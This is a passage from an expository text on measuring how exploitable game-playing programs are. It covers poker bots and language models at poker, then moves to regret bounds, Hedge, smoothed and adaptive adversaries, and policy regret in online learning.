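| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean, but a best response would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from Hyperborean. PULPO, which gives up some safety to win more from weak players, won the competition's other event with an exploitability of 399.

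Most of these programs approximated an equilibrium of a simplified game. Their makers grouped similar hands together, solved the resulting smaller game, and used the solution in the real one. The new measurements showed that as the solving algorithm ran, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose again. This previously unseen problem is a kind of overfitting, and head-to-head matches would be a poor way to detect it.

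Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, ran a self-play algorithm on the full game, without the grouping, and produced Cepheus, a program with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb. They call the game "essentially" solved because even a perfect attacker couldn't be sure of finishing ahead after a lifetime of play. Someone who played the best response to Cepheus without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so with an edge of only about 1 mbb, this attacker would still have a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. By the same arithmetic, an attacker with a best response to the 2010 Hyperborean would need only about 3,700 hands to show that its profit wasn't luck.

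Computing the defense took about 900 years of processor time, more than 4,000 times as much as the best-response calculation. The ratio is rough because the machines differed and the 900 years include some work that turned out to be unnecessary.

Cepheus also made it possible to see how much of a program's weakness shows up against a nearly perfect opponent:

| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
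|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |

Near-equilibrium play won very little from exploitable programs. The 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than its predecessor did, although its exploitability had risen from 267 to 441. (The losses to Cepheus are uncertain by about 2.5 either way.) Near-equilibrium play also won little from A60.

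Johanson, Waugh and colleagues think an adversary who didn't already know a program's complete policy would be unlikely to win as much as the best response does, so these exploitability figures are not forecasts of what the program would lose in practice.

### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The game therefore has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em, which makes an exact best response infeasible to compute. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) instead used local best response, a crude attacker that plays real hands against the program under test.

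The attacker starts by treating every pair of cards the opponent could hold as equally likely. Each time the opponent acts, the attacker asks the program how likely it would have been to act that way with each pair, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as above. It doesn't simplify the cards at all. To choose its own action, it looks one step ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards. Folding counts as 0, and the other options are worth

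calling: W·pot − (1 − W)·cost

betting b: F·pot + (1 − F)·[W′·(pot + b) − (1 − W′)·(cost + b)]

W is the attacker's chance of having the better hand at the end, cost is the number of chips the attacker needs to call, and F is the chance that the opponent folds to the bet. W′ is the attacker's chance of winning against the hands the opponent would not fold.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker can check or bet 10. If it checks, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so checking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 chips. If it bets, the opponent folds 60 per cent of the time, and the attacker has only a 15 per cent chance of winning when called. Betting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.15 × 20 − 0.85 × 10) = 3.8 chips. The attacker therefore bluffs, because this opponent folds a little too often.

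The 2016 competition made a good test because its top three programs were closely matched. Baby Tartanian8 finished first, Slumbot second and Act1 third, and every match between them was decided by less than 24 mbb. Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1 and two earlier Hyperborean entries from the University of Alberta, playing 100,000 hands in each setting. The settings differed in which bets the attacker could make and how long it had to wait before making them.

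| Program | Attacker's winnings when it can only fold or call (mbb) | Attacker's winnings in its best setting (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

All four programs have an exploitability above 3,180 mbb, with 97.5 per cent confidence. Against their worst opponent, they would lose at least four times as much as they would by folding every hand. Even an attacker that never bet won hundreds of mbb from each of them. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to the attacker, so the ranking by exploitability does not match the ranking by results.

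The table omits the winner, Baby Tartanian8, because its makers could not help with the experiment before the deadline. Lisý and Bowling had asked the makers of all three programs. Lisý and Bowling expected the winner to be highly exploitable too, because its makers had removed much of the randomness from its policy to save disk space. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it.

Most of the losses seem to come from grouping hands, which makes the program's estimates of its cards less accurate. The attacker still won about 3,850 mbb from the 2014 Hyperborean even when limited to folding, calling, betting the size of the pot, and going all-in, all of which the program's strategy fully covered.

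### Why these numbers are lower bounds

Local best response plays by the rules of poker, so on average it can't win more than a best response would, but it can win far less. Against a player that calls every bet regardless of its cards, the best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything on any hand that is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response earned only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. It earned 49 when it was forced to wait for the last two betting rounds, and nothing when it could only fold or call.

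A more worrying example is a very large program that Lisý and Bowling call "full cards". It distinguishes every hand but covers only the four options above. When the attacker used the same four, it lost 536 mbb to the program. This loss didn't show that the program was safe, since an exact best response limited to those options wins 90. When the attacker could choose from 56 actions in the last two rounds, it won 2,403, because the program had to treat each bet outside its set as one inside it, and did this badly. The attacker won 1,849 with only a handful of bet sizes from outside this set.

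This makes DeepStack's result hard to interpret. DeepStack doesn't group hands when it decides what to do, and it works from the actual bets instead of translating them. It beat a pool of professional players by 492 mbb over about 45,000 hands. Local best response couldn't beat it with any of the sets of bets tested, and lost by more than 350 mbb. Moravčík and colleagues suggest that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than the older programs, or finding its weaknesses takes an attacker that looks further ahead.

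A theorem bounds DeepStack's exploitability from above. The bound shrinks as DeepStack's estimates of later positions improve and as it uses more computation on each decision. But the theorem assumes that DeepStack considers every legal bet, and to play at human speed it considers only a few. So the guarantee doesn't cover the program that played the professionals. DeepStack is probably harder to exploit than Slumbot, since the same attacker did very well against Slumbot and very badly against DeepStack, but how much harder is unknown.

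### Learned exploiters

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) replaces that rule with reinforcement learning, which can be used because a fixed opponent reduces the game to a single-agent problem. The exploiter trains against the frozen policy, looking ahead through possible continuations and judging positions with a neural network. In games with hidden information, it samples the opponent's hidden cards from the exact Bayesian probabilities. If it used the real cards, it would learn to play as though it could see them.

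Leduc poker, which has six cards, and Liar's Dice are small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly. Against policies trained with A2C, one of the algorithms from the two-box experiment, the method found about 93 per cent of the exploitability in Leduc poker and 97 per cent in Liar's Dice. A near-equilibrium opponent won only about 30 per cent of the maximum possible against the Leduc policy.

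In limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared their exploiter with local best response on very simple opponents. Against a player who acts at random, the exploiter found 99 per cent of the exploitability and local best response found 65 per cent. Against a player who always calls, the exploiter found 69 per cent and local best response found 99 per cent. The second result counts less against the exploiter than it seems to, because local best response assumes that betting will stop after its own move, which suits an opponent who never bets.

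Learning is also an expensive way to get an answer that could be calculated. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, compared with 30 millionths of a second for the exact method. And a learned exploiter can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the defender. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program and attacked saved versions of it. Their exploiter learned to beat an early version but none of the later ones, probably because it never won a game by accident and so had no success to learn from. Even the finished program couldn't beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine, so the failure hardly shows that it was safe. (The method did find a way to beat a Go program.)

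Exploitability can also fail to separate strong players from weak ones. In chess, a strong player with one losing line and a player who resigns on the first move are both as exploitable as possible, because a best response beats either one every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training an exploiter needs, which would distinguish the two players.

A more recent measurement comes from Liar's Poker, a bluffing game once popular on Wall Street. Each player has a private set of digits and bids on how many times some digit appears across all the hands. Bidding continues until all the other players challenge the latest bid. The bidder wins 1 from each opponent if the bid was right and pays 1 to each if it was wrong. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly by self-play on a small version with three digits per player.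 They tested it against trading-floor veterans, then trained exploiters against frozen copies of it.

Solly won 17 units over 100 hands against two human experts, with a standard error of 15, so it was at least roughly their equal. An exploiter playing against two copies of Solly won about 25 units per 100 hands. In the two-player game, the exploiter won 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. Solly had trained on billions of hands, while each exploiter used a smaller network and trained for a million steps.

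The exploiters' winnings fell from about 1 unit a hand against a barely trained Solly to 0.25 against later versions, so self-play made the policy harder to exploit. Dewey and colleagues also tried a larger exploiter network, which did no better, but they still describe their scores as lower bounds.

### Language models at the card table

Nearly all the evidence from recent tests of large language models at poker comes from matches. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, played models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 against their company's near-equilibrium program for no-limit hold'em. All the models finished far below the program's level, although models had improved dramatically over the years. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that a language model given written strategy rules did much better, performing within the range of conventional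 poker programs against a strong benchmark opponent. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran seven models through 50 tournaments, but these totaled only 1,000 hands, which is very few for a game with so much luck.

A model's loss to a near-equilibrium program is a lower bound on its exploitability, because a best response would win at least as much. Results from old limit programs suggest that this bound may be far below the model's actual exploitability. The 2009 Hyperborean lost 19 mbb to Cepheus but would have lost 441 to a best response. So a language model that does well against a near-equilibrium program may still be easy to exploit.

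Some evidence suggests that a determined attacker would do well against language models. Solly won 60 per cent of 1,000 hands of two-player Liar's Poker against GPT-4.1 and 55 per cent against o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Dewey and colleagues found that both models bid predictably from the probabilities, and generally as if nobody was bluffing. They suspect that people who adapt would easily beat such models in games with several players, because the models' bids reveal their hands. They didn't test this, and newer models may play differently.

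Someone could run local best response on a language model, but it would take a lot of computation. The attacker needs to know what the model would do with each of 1,326 possible hands, after each bet the attacker considers making. Lisý and Bowling estimate that this takes up to 1,327 times as much computation as an ordinary match if the attacker considers a single bet size. With 56 sizes, the multiple would be about 74,000. Some poker programs avoid most of this computation by working out their policy for all hands at once, but a language model normally answers for one hand at a time. It also usually returns an action instead of a probability, so the attacker would have to ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers. If the model can recall earlier hands, its play may change from hand to hand even when its weights are frozen, and the attacker has to treat the whole session as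 one long game.

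## Nonstationarity and regret

An attacker can keep relying on what it has learned about a fixed poker program, because the program's strategy doesn't change. When a learner's environment keeps changing, what it learned earlier may no longer hold, and how much this hurts its performance depends on the source of the change.

The mildest case is drift, where the environment changes regardless of what the learner does, as traffic does for the taxi driver. An oblivious opponent wants the learner to fail and may know its method, but has to fix all its moves before play starts, like an examiner who knows which topics students skip and prints every paper in advance. An adaptive opponent chooses each move after seeing what the learner has done so far, as spammers do when they reword their messages once a filter starts catching them.

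Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, distinguish adaptive from oblivious opponents by which of the learner's actions can affect the loss. Let xₜ be the learner's action in round t and fₜ the loss function for that round, with values between 0 and 1, where lower is better. In general the loss is fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), which can depend on everything the learner has done. Against an oblivious opponent it is fₜ(xₜ), so earlier actions make no difference. Drift has the same form, so a guarantee that holds against every oblivious opponent also covers drift.

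### When the past stops representing the future

Suppose a bank tests two rules for spotting fraud on 1,000 past payments and adopts the better one. The bank is relying on each rule's error rate in the sample being close to its true error rate. If the payments are independent draws from one source, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of being off by more than 0.05 is at most 2·exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²), or about 0.013 for each rule. The bank is also relying on next month's payments coming from the same source.

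Drift breaks the second step because the bank's estimate, though accurate, describes last month's fraud. An adaptive opponent can also break the first step, because fraudsters who respond to the bank's decisions make each payment depend on earlier ones. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020), if the opponent fixes a sequence of distributions in advance, the draws are still independent, and for simple enough sets of rules the sample averages all stay close to their expected values, but this can fail against an adaptive opponent. The same can happen without malice, as when drivers react to traffic forecasts.

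Picking whatever has worked best so far can then fail badly. Imagine a forecaster who predicts 0 or 1 each day by copying whichever constant prediction has made fewer mistakes, choosing 0 if they are tied. If the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, she is wrong every day, while someone who always said 0 would be right half the time. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, attribute this to instability, since one changed outcome can reverse the method's choice.

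Every deterministic method has this problem. An opponent who knows the method can work out each prediction and produce the other outcome, making the learner wrong in all T rounds. This is called a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. He built a sequence that differs from the nth entry in the nth place, for every n. One of the two constant predictions is right in each round, so the better of them is right at least T/2 times.

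An opponent can run a deterministic method in advance, without watching the learner, and set each outcome to the opposite of the prediction. In the worst case, the difference between oblivious and adaptive opponents therefore matters only for randomized learners, as Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) observe in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*. The opponent must know the method, be able to run it, and control the outcomes, none of which is true of the weather.

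As in matching pennies, a forecaster who tosses a fair coin will be right half the time on average whatever the opponent does. But she will be right only half the time even when the outcome is 1 every day. A good learner has to favor what has worked without becoming easy to predict.

### Hedge

To measure how well a learner manages this, researchers usually compare it with the best single action in hindsight. External regret after T rounds is

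R = [f₁(x₁) + … + f_T(x_T)] − min over y of [f₁(y) + … + f_T(y)]

where the opponent's moves stay as they actually were. (If the opponent would have reacted differently to y, external regret ignores that, while a stricter measure called policy regret counts it.)

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's Hedge algorithm keeps this regret small. Each of the N actions starts with a weight of 1. In every round, the learner picks an action with probability proportional to its weight. It then sees what every action would have lost and multiplies each action's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a learning rate chosen in advance.

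For example, set η to 0.693, so that a loss of 1 halves an action's weight. With two actions, A and B, the learner starts by choosing each with probability 1/2. If A loses 1 and B loses nothing, the weights become 0.5 and 1, and A's probability falls to 1/3. A second such round lowers it to 1/5. If B then loses 1 and A loses nothing, the weights become 0.25 and 0.5, and A's probability returns to 1/3. The action with the lower total loss is always more likely to be chosen, but the other's probability never reaches zero.

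A rate of 0.693 is far too jumpy for a long game. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the rate and guarantee that Freund and Schapire found:

η = √(8 ln N / T), which ensures that expected regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2)

For 10,000 rounds and two actions, η is about 0.024 and the regret is at most 59, or 0.006 per round. With a thousand actions, the regret is at most 186.

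The proof follows the total weight, which starts at N. Let L be Hedge's expected total loss and L* the total loss of the best action. Hoeffding's lemma, which *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) uses for a relative of Hedge, shows that each round multiplies the total weight by at most exp(−η × Hedge's expected loss that round + η²/8). After T rounds the total is therefore at most N·exp(−ηL + Tη²/8). It is also at least exp(−ηL*), because that is the weight of the best action alone. Putting the two together and taking logarithms,

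L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term comes from the learner's initial ignorance, and a faster learning rate reduces it. The second comes from overreacting to losses, and a faster rate increases it. At the η above, the two terms are equal, at about 29 each in the example. The proof doesn't depend on where the losses come from, so the guarantee holds under drift and against both oblivious and adaptive opponents, provided that the opponent can't see the learner's random choice before setting the losses.

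No method can guarantee a regret much below 40 over 10,000 days. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, every method makes 5,000 mistakes on average. But whichever of the two constant predictions turns out better will, by luck, make about 40 fewer on average.

### How much an adversary slows learning

Regret can grow much more slowly in a fixed environment. Suppose each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and measure regret against the action with the lowest expected loss. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) shows that a version of Hedge then has a regret of at most (4 ln N + 25)/Δ, where Δ is the gap in expected loss between the best action and the next best. This bound doesn't depend on T, so with two actions and a gap of 0.1, it is 278 for a game of any length. The adversarial guarantee is better for 10,000 rounds, at 59,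 but grows to 5,887 for 100 million rounds.

The comparison is similar for bandit problems, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. In a fixed bandit, telling apart two arms that differ by Δ takes a number of pulls proportional to (ln T)/Δ², and every pull of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret is proportional to (ln T)/Δ. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no consistently good method can beat logarithmic growth. An adversary can make an arm look bad for a while and then improve it, so the learner has to keep checking. The usual method is EXP3, which is Hedge with estimates in place of the unobserved losses. Arora and colleagues quote its regret bound as √(7TN ln N), which is 312 for 10,000 rounds and two arms.

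These are the best possible growth rates, leaving out constants:

| What the learner sees | Fixed random environment | Adversarial environment |
|---|---|---|
| The loss of every action | Stays bounded | √(T ln N) |
| Only its own loss | ln T | √(TN) |

Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies ln T by 1.5 and √T by 10. But the middle column assumes that the gap stays the same as the game gets longer. Suppose instead that two actions differ by only 0.01 and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. The learner can hardly tell which is better, and choosing the worse one half the time gives it a regret of 50. So a fixed environment with a gap this small causes about as much regret as an adversary. With a handful of actions, an adversary can increase regret by at most a constant factor over the worst fixed environment.

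### Low regret can still mean poor results

Regret measures the learner against the best single action, which may itself do badly. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays Rock for the first half of the games and Paper for the second half. Over 10,000 games, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the totals are:

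| Policy | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Rock | 0 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Always Paper | +5,000 | 0 | +5,000 |
| Always Scissors | −5,000 | +5,000 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper, then Scissors | +5,000 | +5,000 | +10,000 |

Payoffs here span a range of 2 instead of 1, which doubles Hedge's bound to 148. Hedge's expected total is therefore at least 4,852, far more than equilibrium play would earn. Halfway through, Paper is 10,000 points ahead of Scissors. The opponent plays only Paper from then on, so Scissors gains a point every game, but it still finishes 5,000 behind. Because Paper stays ahead, Hedge keeps playing it to the end and draws those games, although switching to Scissors would have won them. If the opponent cycled through Rock, Paper and Scissors, no single action would earn anything overall, so a learner could score zero and still have no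 regret.

In a zero-sum game, low regret guarantees an average payoff not far below the minimax value v. An equilibrium policy would have averaged at least v against whatever mix of moves the opponent played, so at least one single action would have too. A learner with regret R over T rounds therefore averages at least v − R/T. Unlike an equilibrium policy, the learner is also guaranteed more when a single action would have averaged more than v against the opponent.

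We can set a stricter standard by comparing the learner with a richer set of plans. There are about 60,000 plans of the form "play one move, then switch to another after game s". If Hedge treats each plan as an action, its regret bound rises only to about 470, and it guarantees an expected total of at least 9,530. But if we include every possible sequence of 10,000 moves, the bound is 14,823 and Hedge guarantees only −4,823, which is worse than the 0 that uniform play guarantees.

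### Thresholds on a line

In Hedge's bound, the difficulty of competing with a set of plans grows with the logarithm of the set's size, so the bound is no use for infinite sets. Statistical learning can handle many infinite sets because, when the data are random, the difficulty depends on the set's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in the set can label in every possible way.

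Threshold rules form one of the simplest infinite sets. The learner has to say whether a given x is at most a hidden number θ between 0 and 1. Thresholds can label any single point "yes" or "no", but they can't label two points in every way, because a smaller number can't get "no" when a larger one gets "yes". Their VC dimension is therefore 1.

This makes them easy to learn from random draws. Suppose the learner says yes exactly when x is no larger than some earlier x whose answer was yes. It then makes a mistake only when x is the largest yes so far. The largest yes among the first t draws, if there is one, is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is the latest is at most 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, which is less than 10.

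Now let an opponent choose the points and the answers. It always asks about the midpoint of the range where θ could still be, and always answers the opposite of what the learner predicted:

| Round | x | Learner predicts | Answer | θ is now between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | no | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | no | yes | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | no | yes | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | yes | no | 0.375 and 0.4375 |

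The range halves every round but never becomes empty, so some threshold always fits every answer given so far. This is worse for the learner than the diagonal argument, where the best constant prediction might have been wrong half the time. The learner is wrong in all T rounds and one rule in the set is never wrong, so all T mistakes count as regret.

The learner still fails if it randomizes. The opponent can ask about the midpoint of the remaining range each time and choose the answer by coin toss, which makes any learner wrong half the time on average. It can do all of this before the game starts, so even an oblivious opponent can make thresholds impossible to learn, because it is completely free to choose the points.

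The Littlestone dimension measures this kind of difficulty. It is the depth of the deepest complete tree of questions in which each answer leads to a different next question and every path of answers fits some rule in the set. It equals the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when some rule in the set fits all the answers. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, recall that a set is learnable against an unrestricted opponent, whether oblivious or adaptive, exactly when this dimension is finite. The dimension is infinite for thresholds between 0 and 1.

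*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) points out that this gap requires an opponent with infinite precision, which is unrealistic. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) proves that if only N evenly spaced points are allowed, the Littlestone dimension of thresholds is log₂(N + 1), rounded down. For a million points, that is 19. The learner can limit its mistakes to 19 by predicting with the majority of the thresholds still possible, since each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. Over 10,000 rounds, the adversary can therefore force 19 mistakes, while random draws would cause up to 10.

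The numbers are larger for richer sets of rules. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives exact formulas for rules that label a point positive if it lies in one or more separate stretches of a line. With up to ten stretches on a million points, an opponent can force 320 mistakes, while the VC dimension is only 20.

Daga and Ramu also found that the learner with the best worst-case guarantee makes more mistakes on average than the natural method when the points arrive at random. The natural method learns a single interval by waiting for a yes and then searching for each end separately. On seven points, an opponent can force it to make five mistakes, while the optimal learner makes at most four. The natural method's worst case is also one mistake higher than the optimal learner's for about half of all line lengths up to 100,000.

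### Smoothed adversaries

The halving game works only if the opponent can place points in ever smaller intervals. Alexander Rakhlin and colleagues, in *Online Learning* (2011), asked what happens if that placement is slightly imprecise, and Haghtalab and colleagues gave a nearly complete answer for adaptive opponents. In each round, their opponent picks a distribution, and the point is drawn at random from it. The distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. At σ = 1, every draw is uniform. At σ = 0.01, the opponent must spread its draws over at least a hundredth of the line, though it can choose which hundredth after seeing everything so far. It can still choose the answers freely.

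In the halving game with σ = 0.01, the range for θ is narrower than 0.01 after seven rounds. From then on, the opponent can't be sure of landing inside it. Each further halving of the range also halves the chance of a hit, so each new mistake takes about twice as long to force as the last. In 10,000 rounds, this strategy produces roughly 20 mistakes instead of 10,000.

For a set of rules with VC dimension d, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that expected regret needn't exceed about

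√(T·d·ln(T/(dσ))) + d·ln(T/(dσ))

leaving out constants and some very slowly growing factors. No method can do much better. For thresholds over 10,000 rounds, reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the first term by only about 15 per cent.

Their learner replaces the infinite set of rules with a finite set that contains a close substitute for each rule, such as a fine grid of thresholds, and runs Hedge on that set. This works as long as few points land between a threshold and its nearest substitute, but an adaptive opponent might place many points in one of those gaps.

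To show that it can't, Haghtalab and colleagues describe another way to generate the same game. In each round, nature makes k uniform draws, and the opponent's point is one of these draws whenever any of them falls in the region the opponent has chosen. The probability that all k draws miss the region in at least one of T rounds is at most T(1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 0.01, T = 10,000 and k = 2,000, that is about 0.00002. So the opponent almost always picks from a pool of uniform points, and no sliver can contain more of the opponent's points than it has points from the pool. The pool doesn't depend on the opponent's choices, so ordinary statistics applies to it.

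This gives considerable support to the objection that worst-case analysis judges methods by inputs that never occur in practice. Haghtalab and colleagues raise the same objection, citing the simplex method for linear programming, which is always fast in practice but takes exponential time on contrived inputs. The infinite gap between random and adversarial thresholds seems to be the same kind of result, since a slight blur removes it. But the square-root rate still holds under the blur, and so does the diagonal argument, because the opponent still controls the answers. Whether a given opponent's inputs are blurred at all is also an empirical question. Measurement error blurs a physical reading, but someone typing into a program can choose the input exactly.

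The learner in this result also has to know the distribution that limits the opponent, which here is uniform. Real data rarely come with such a distribution attached. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, showed that learning is still possible without this knowledge, with regret of about √(dT/σ), but that the price is steep. For some set of rules with VC dimension d, every learner can be made to expect at least

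min( (1/12)·√(dT(1 − σ)/σ), T/24 )

mistakes, even though one rule in the set is always right. With d = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this is 83 for σ = 0.01 and 417 for σ = 0.0001. The second figure is T/24, so at that σ the opponent is already forcing mistakes at a constant rate.

Blanchard's method is also complicated. In ordinary statistics, a learner can pick the rule with the fewest past errors, and there is plenty of good software for that. In 2016, Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren proved that such software isn't enough to make learning against an unrestricted adversary computationally tractable, even with finitely many rules. Voitovych and colleagues show that it is enough against a smoothed adversary. In each round, their learner adds fresh random noise to the score of every past example and picks the rule that then looks best. The noise stops one changed answer from reversing the choice, and the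 learner doesn't need to be given σ or the distribution. Its regret is about √d times the best possible.

Giving the opponent even slight control over the inputs can make regret grow faster. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, studied the use of linear formulas to predict numbers chosen by an opponent. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the best possible regret grows with the logarithm of T. If the opponent has any freedom over the inputs and there are at least two input variables, the best possible regret grows with √T.

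An opponent's ability to react to the learner matters less consistently. Blanchard and Kpotufe considered opponents who must choose from a given family of distributions. For linear classifiers, any family that is learnable against oblivious opponents is also learnable against adaptive ones, though perhaps more slowly. For some other sets of rules, including some with a VC dimension of 1, they found families that are learnable only against oblivious opponents.

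Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026) showed in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* exactly how constrained an adaptive opponent must be for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension to be learnable. There must be a single reference distribution such that any region with little probability under it also has little probability under every distribution the opponent may choose. If no such distribution exists, the opponent has infinitely many separate regions, each of which it can hit with at least some fixed probability. It can then order these regions like points on a line, hide a threshold among them, and play the halving game.

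## Opponents that remember and respond

External regret compares the learner's performance with that of the best fixed action, both measured against the moves the opponent actually made. This comparison is fair if the opponent is oblivious, but an adaptive opponent would have responded to the fixed action with different moves.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how misleading this can be. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 and the cooperator earns nothing. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, two simple learners do as follows:

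| Learner | Earnings | Best fixed action against the opponent's actual moves | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Always defects | 200.8 | 200.8 | 0 |

Judged by external regret, the learner that earned a third as much played perfectly. The 1,000 in the first row is what defection would have earned against an opponent who kept cooperating, but tit-for-tat would have allowed only one profitable defection. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game to make this point. Two players who both keep their external regret low end up defecting and earn 0.2 a round, while two tit-for-tat players would earn 0.6.

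Arora and colleagues add that a learner can lower its external regret by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose one action provokes the opponent into assigning the maximum loss to every action in the next round. A learner that keeps playing it has almost no external regret, because no other action would have done better after the first round.

Their replacement is policy regret. Write X₁, X₂ and so on for the learner's actions and, as before, fₜ for the loss in round t. Policy regret is

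E[f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₁, X₂) + … + f_T(X₁, …, X_T)] − min over y of [f₁(y) + f₂(y, y) + … + f_T(y, …, y)]

The second part is what the learner would have lost by playing y from the first round, with the opponent responding to y throughout. In the example, policy regret is 0 for always cooperating and 399.2 for always defecting. Against an oblivious opponent, policy regret and external regret are the same.

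A learner can't always keep both kinds of regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes an opponent that sets the learner's payoff based on its previous two actions. If those were the same, the learner earns 1/2 for repeating the action and 1 for changing it. If they were different, it earns nothing for any action. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that never changes earns about 5,000 and has no policy regret, but its external regret is about 5,000 because a different action would have earned 1 in any single round. A learner that alternates between two actions earns almost nothing and has almost no external regret, but its policy regret is about 5,000 because it would have earned that much by never changing.

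Arora, Dinitz and colleagues doubt that a self-interested opponent would behave like this. They prove that if both players use methods that react only slightly to the last few rounds, as Hedge and EXP3 do, low external regret implies low policy regret. The proof depends on this weak response, and Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues object that requiring it excludes much of the adaptation that policy regret is meant to capture.

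### One first move, punished forever

Arora and colleagues give a short proof that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T, the number of rounds, against every adaptive opponent.

Before play starts, the learner's method sets the probability of each possible first move. Let y be the most likely first move and p its probability. The opponent assigns every action a loss of 0 in the first round. If the learner's first move was y, the opponent assigns every action a loss of 1 in each later round. Otherwise, it keeps assigning losses of 0.

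The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1). Playing any fixed action other than y would have incurred no loss, so the policy regret is also p(T − 1). With k actions, p is at least 1/k, so this regret grows linearly with T. A learner that tosses a fair coin between two actions for 10,000 rounds has a policy regret of about 5,000. Its external regret is zero, because in each round every action has the same loss.

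An opponent can also target a particular method for the whole game. Arora and colleagues describe one that runs its own copy of EXP3 on the learner's results and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability the copy gives it. Any arm that EXP3 favors then has a higher loss, so EXP3's probabilities drift towards an even mix, and it loses about 1/k a round. A learner that always pulled the same arm would lose very little by comparison, because the copy would give that arm a lower probability after it lost, which would reduce its later losses.

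### Opponents with short memories

The first-move proof requires an opponent with unbounded memory. Arora and colleagues say an opponent has memory m if the loss it assigns depends only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious opponent has memory 0. A penalty for switching actions has memory 1 and can arise without an opponent.

If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, a simple change makes any good bandit method work. The learner divides the game into blocks of τ rounds, plays one action throughout each block, and then gives the method the block's average loss as if it came from a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current action, so it assigns the same loss as if the learner had always played that action. Actions from earlier blocks can therefore distort the average only through the first m rounds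 of each block.

If the original method has an external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then for blocks longer than m

policy regret ≤ τ·R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

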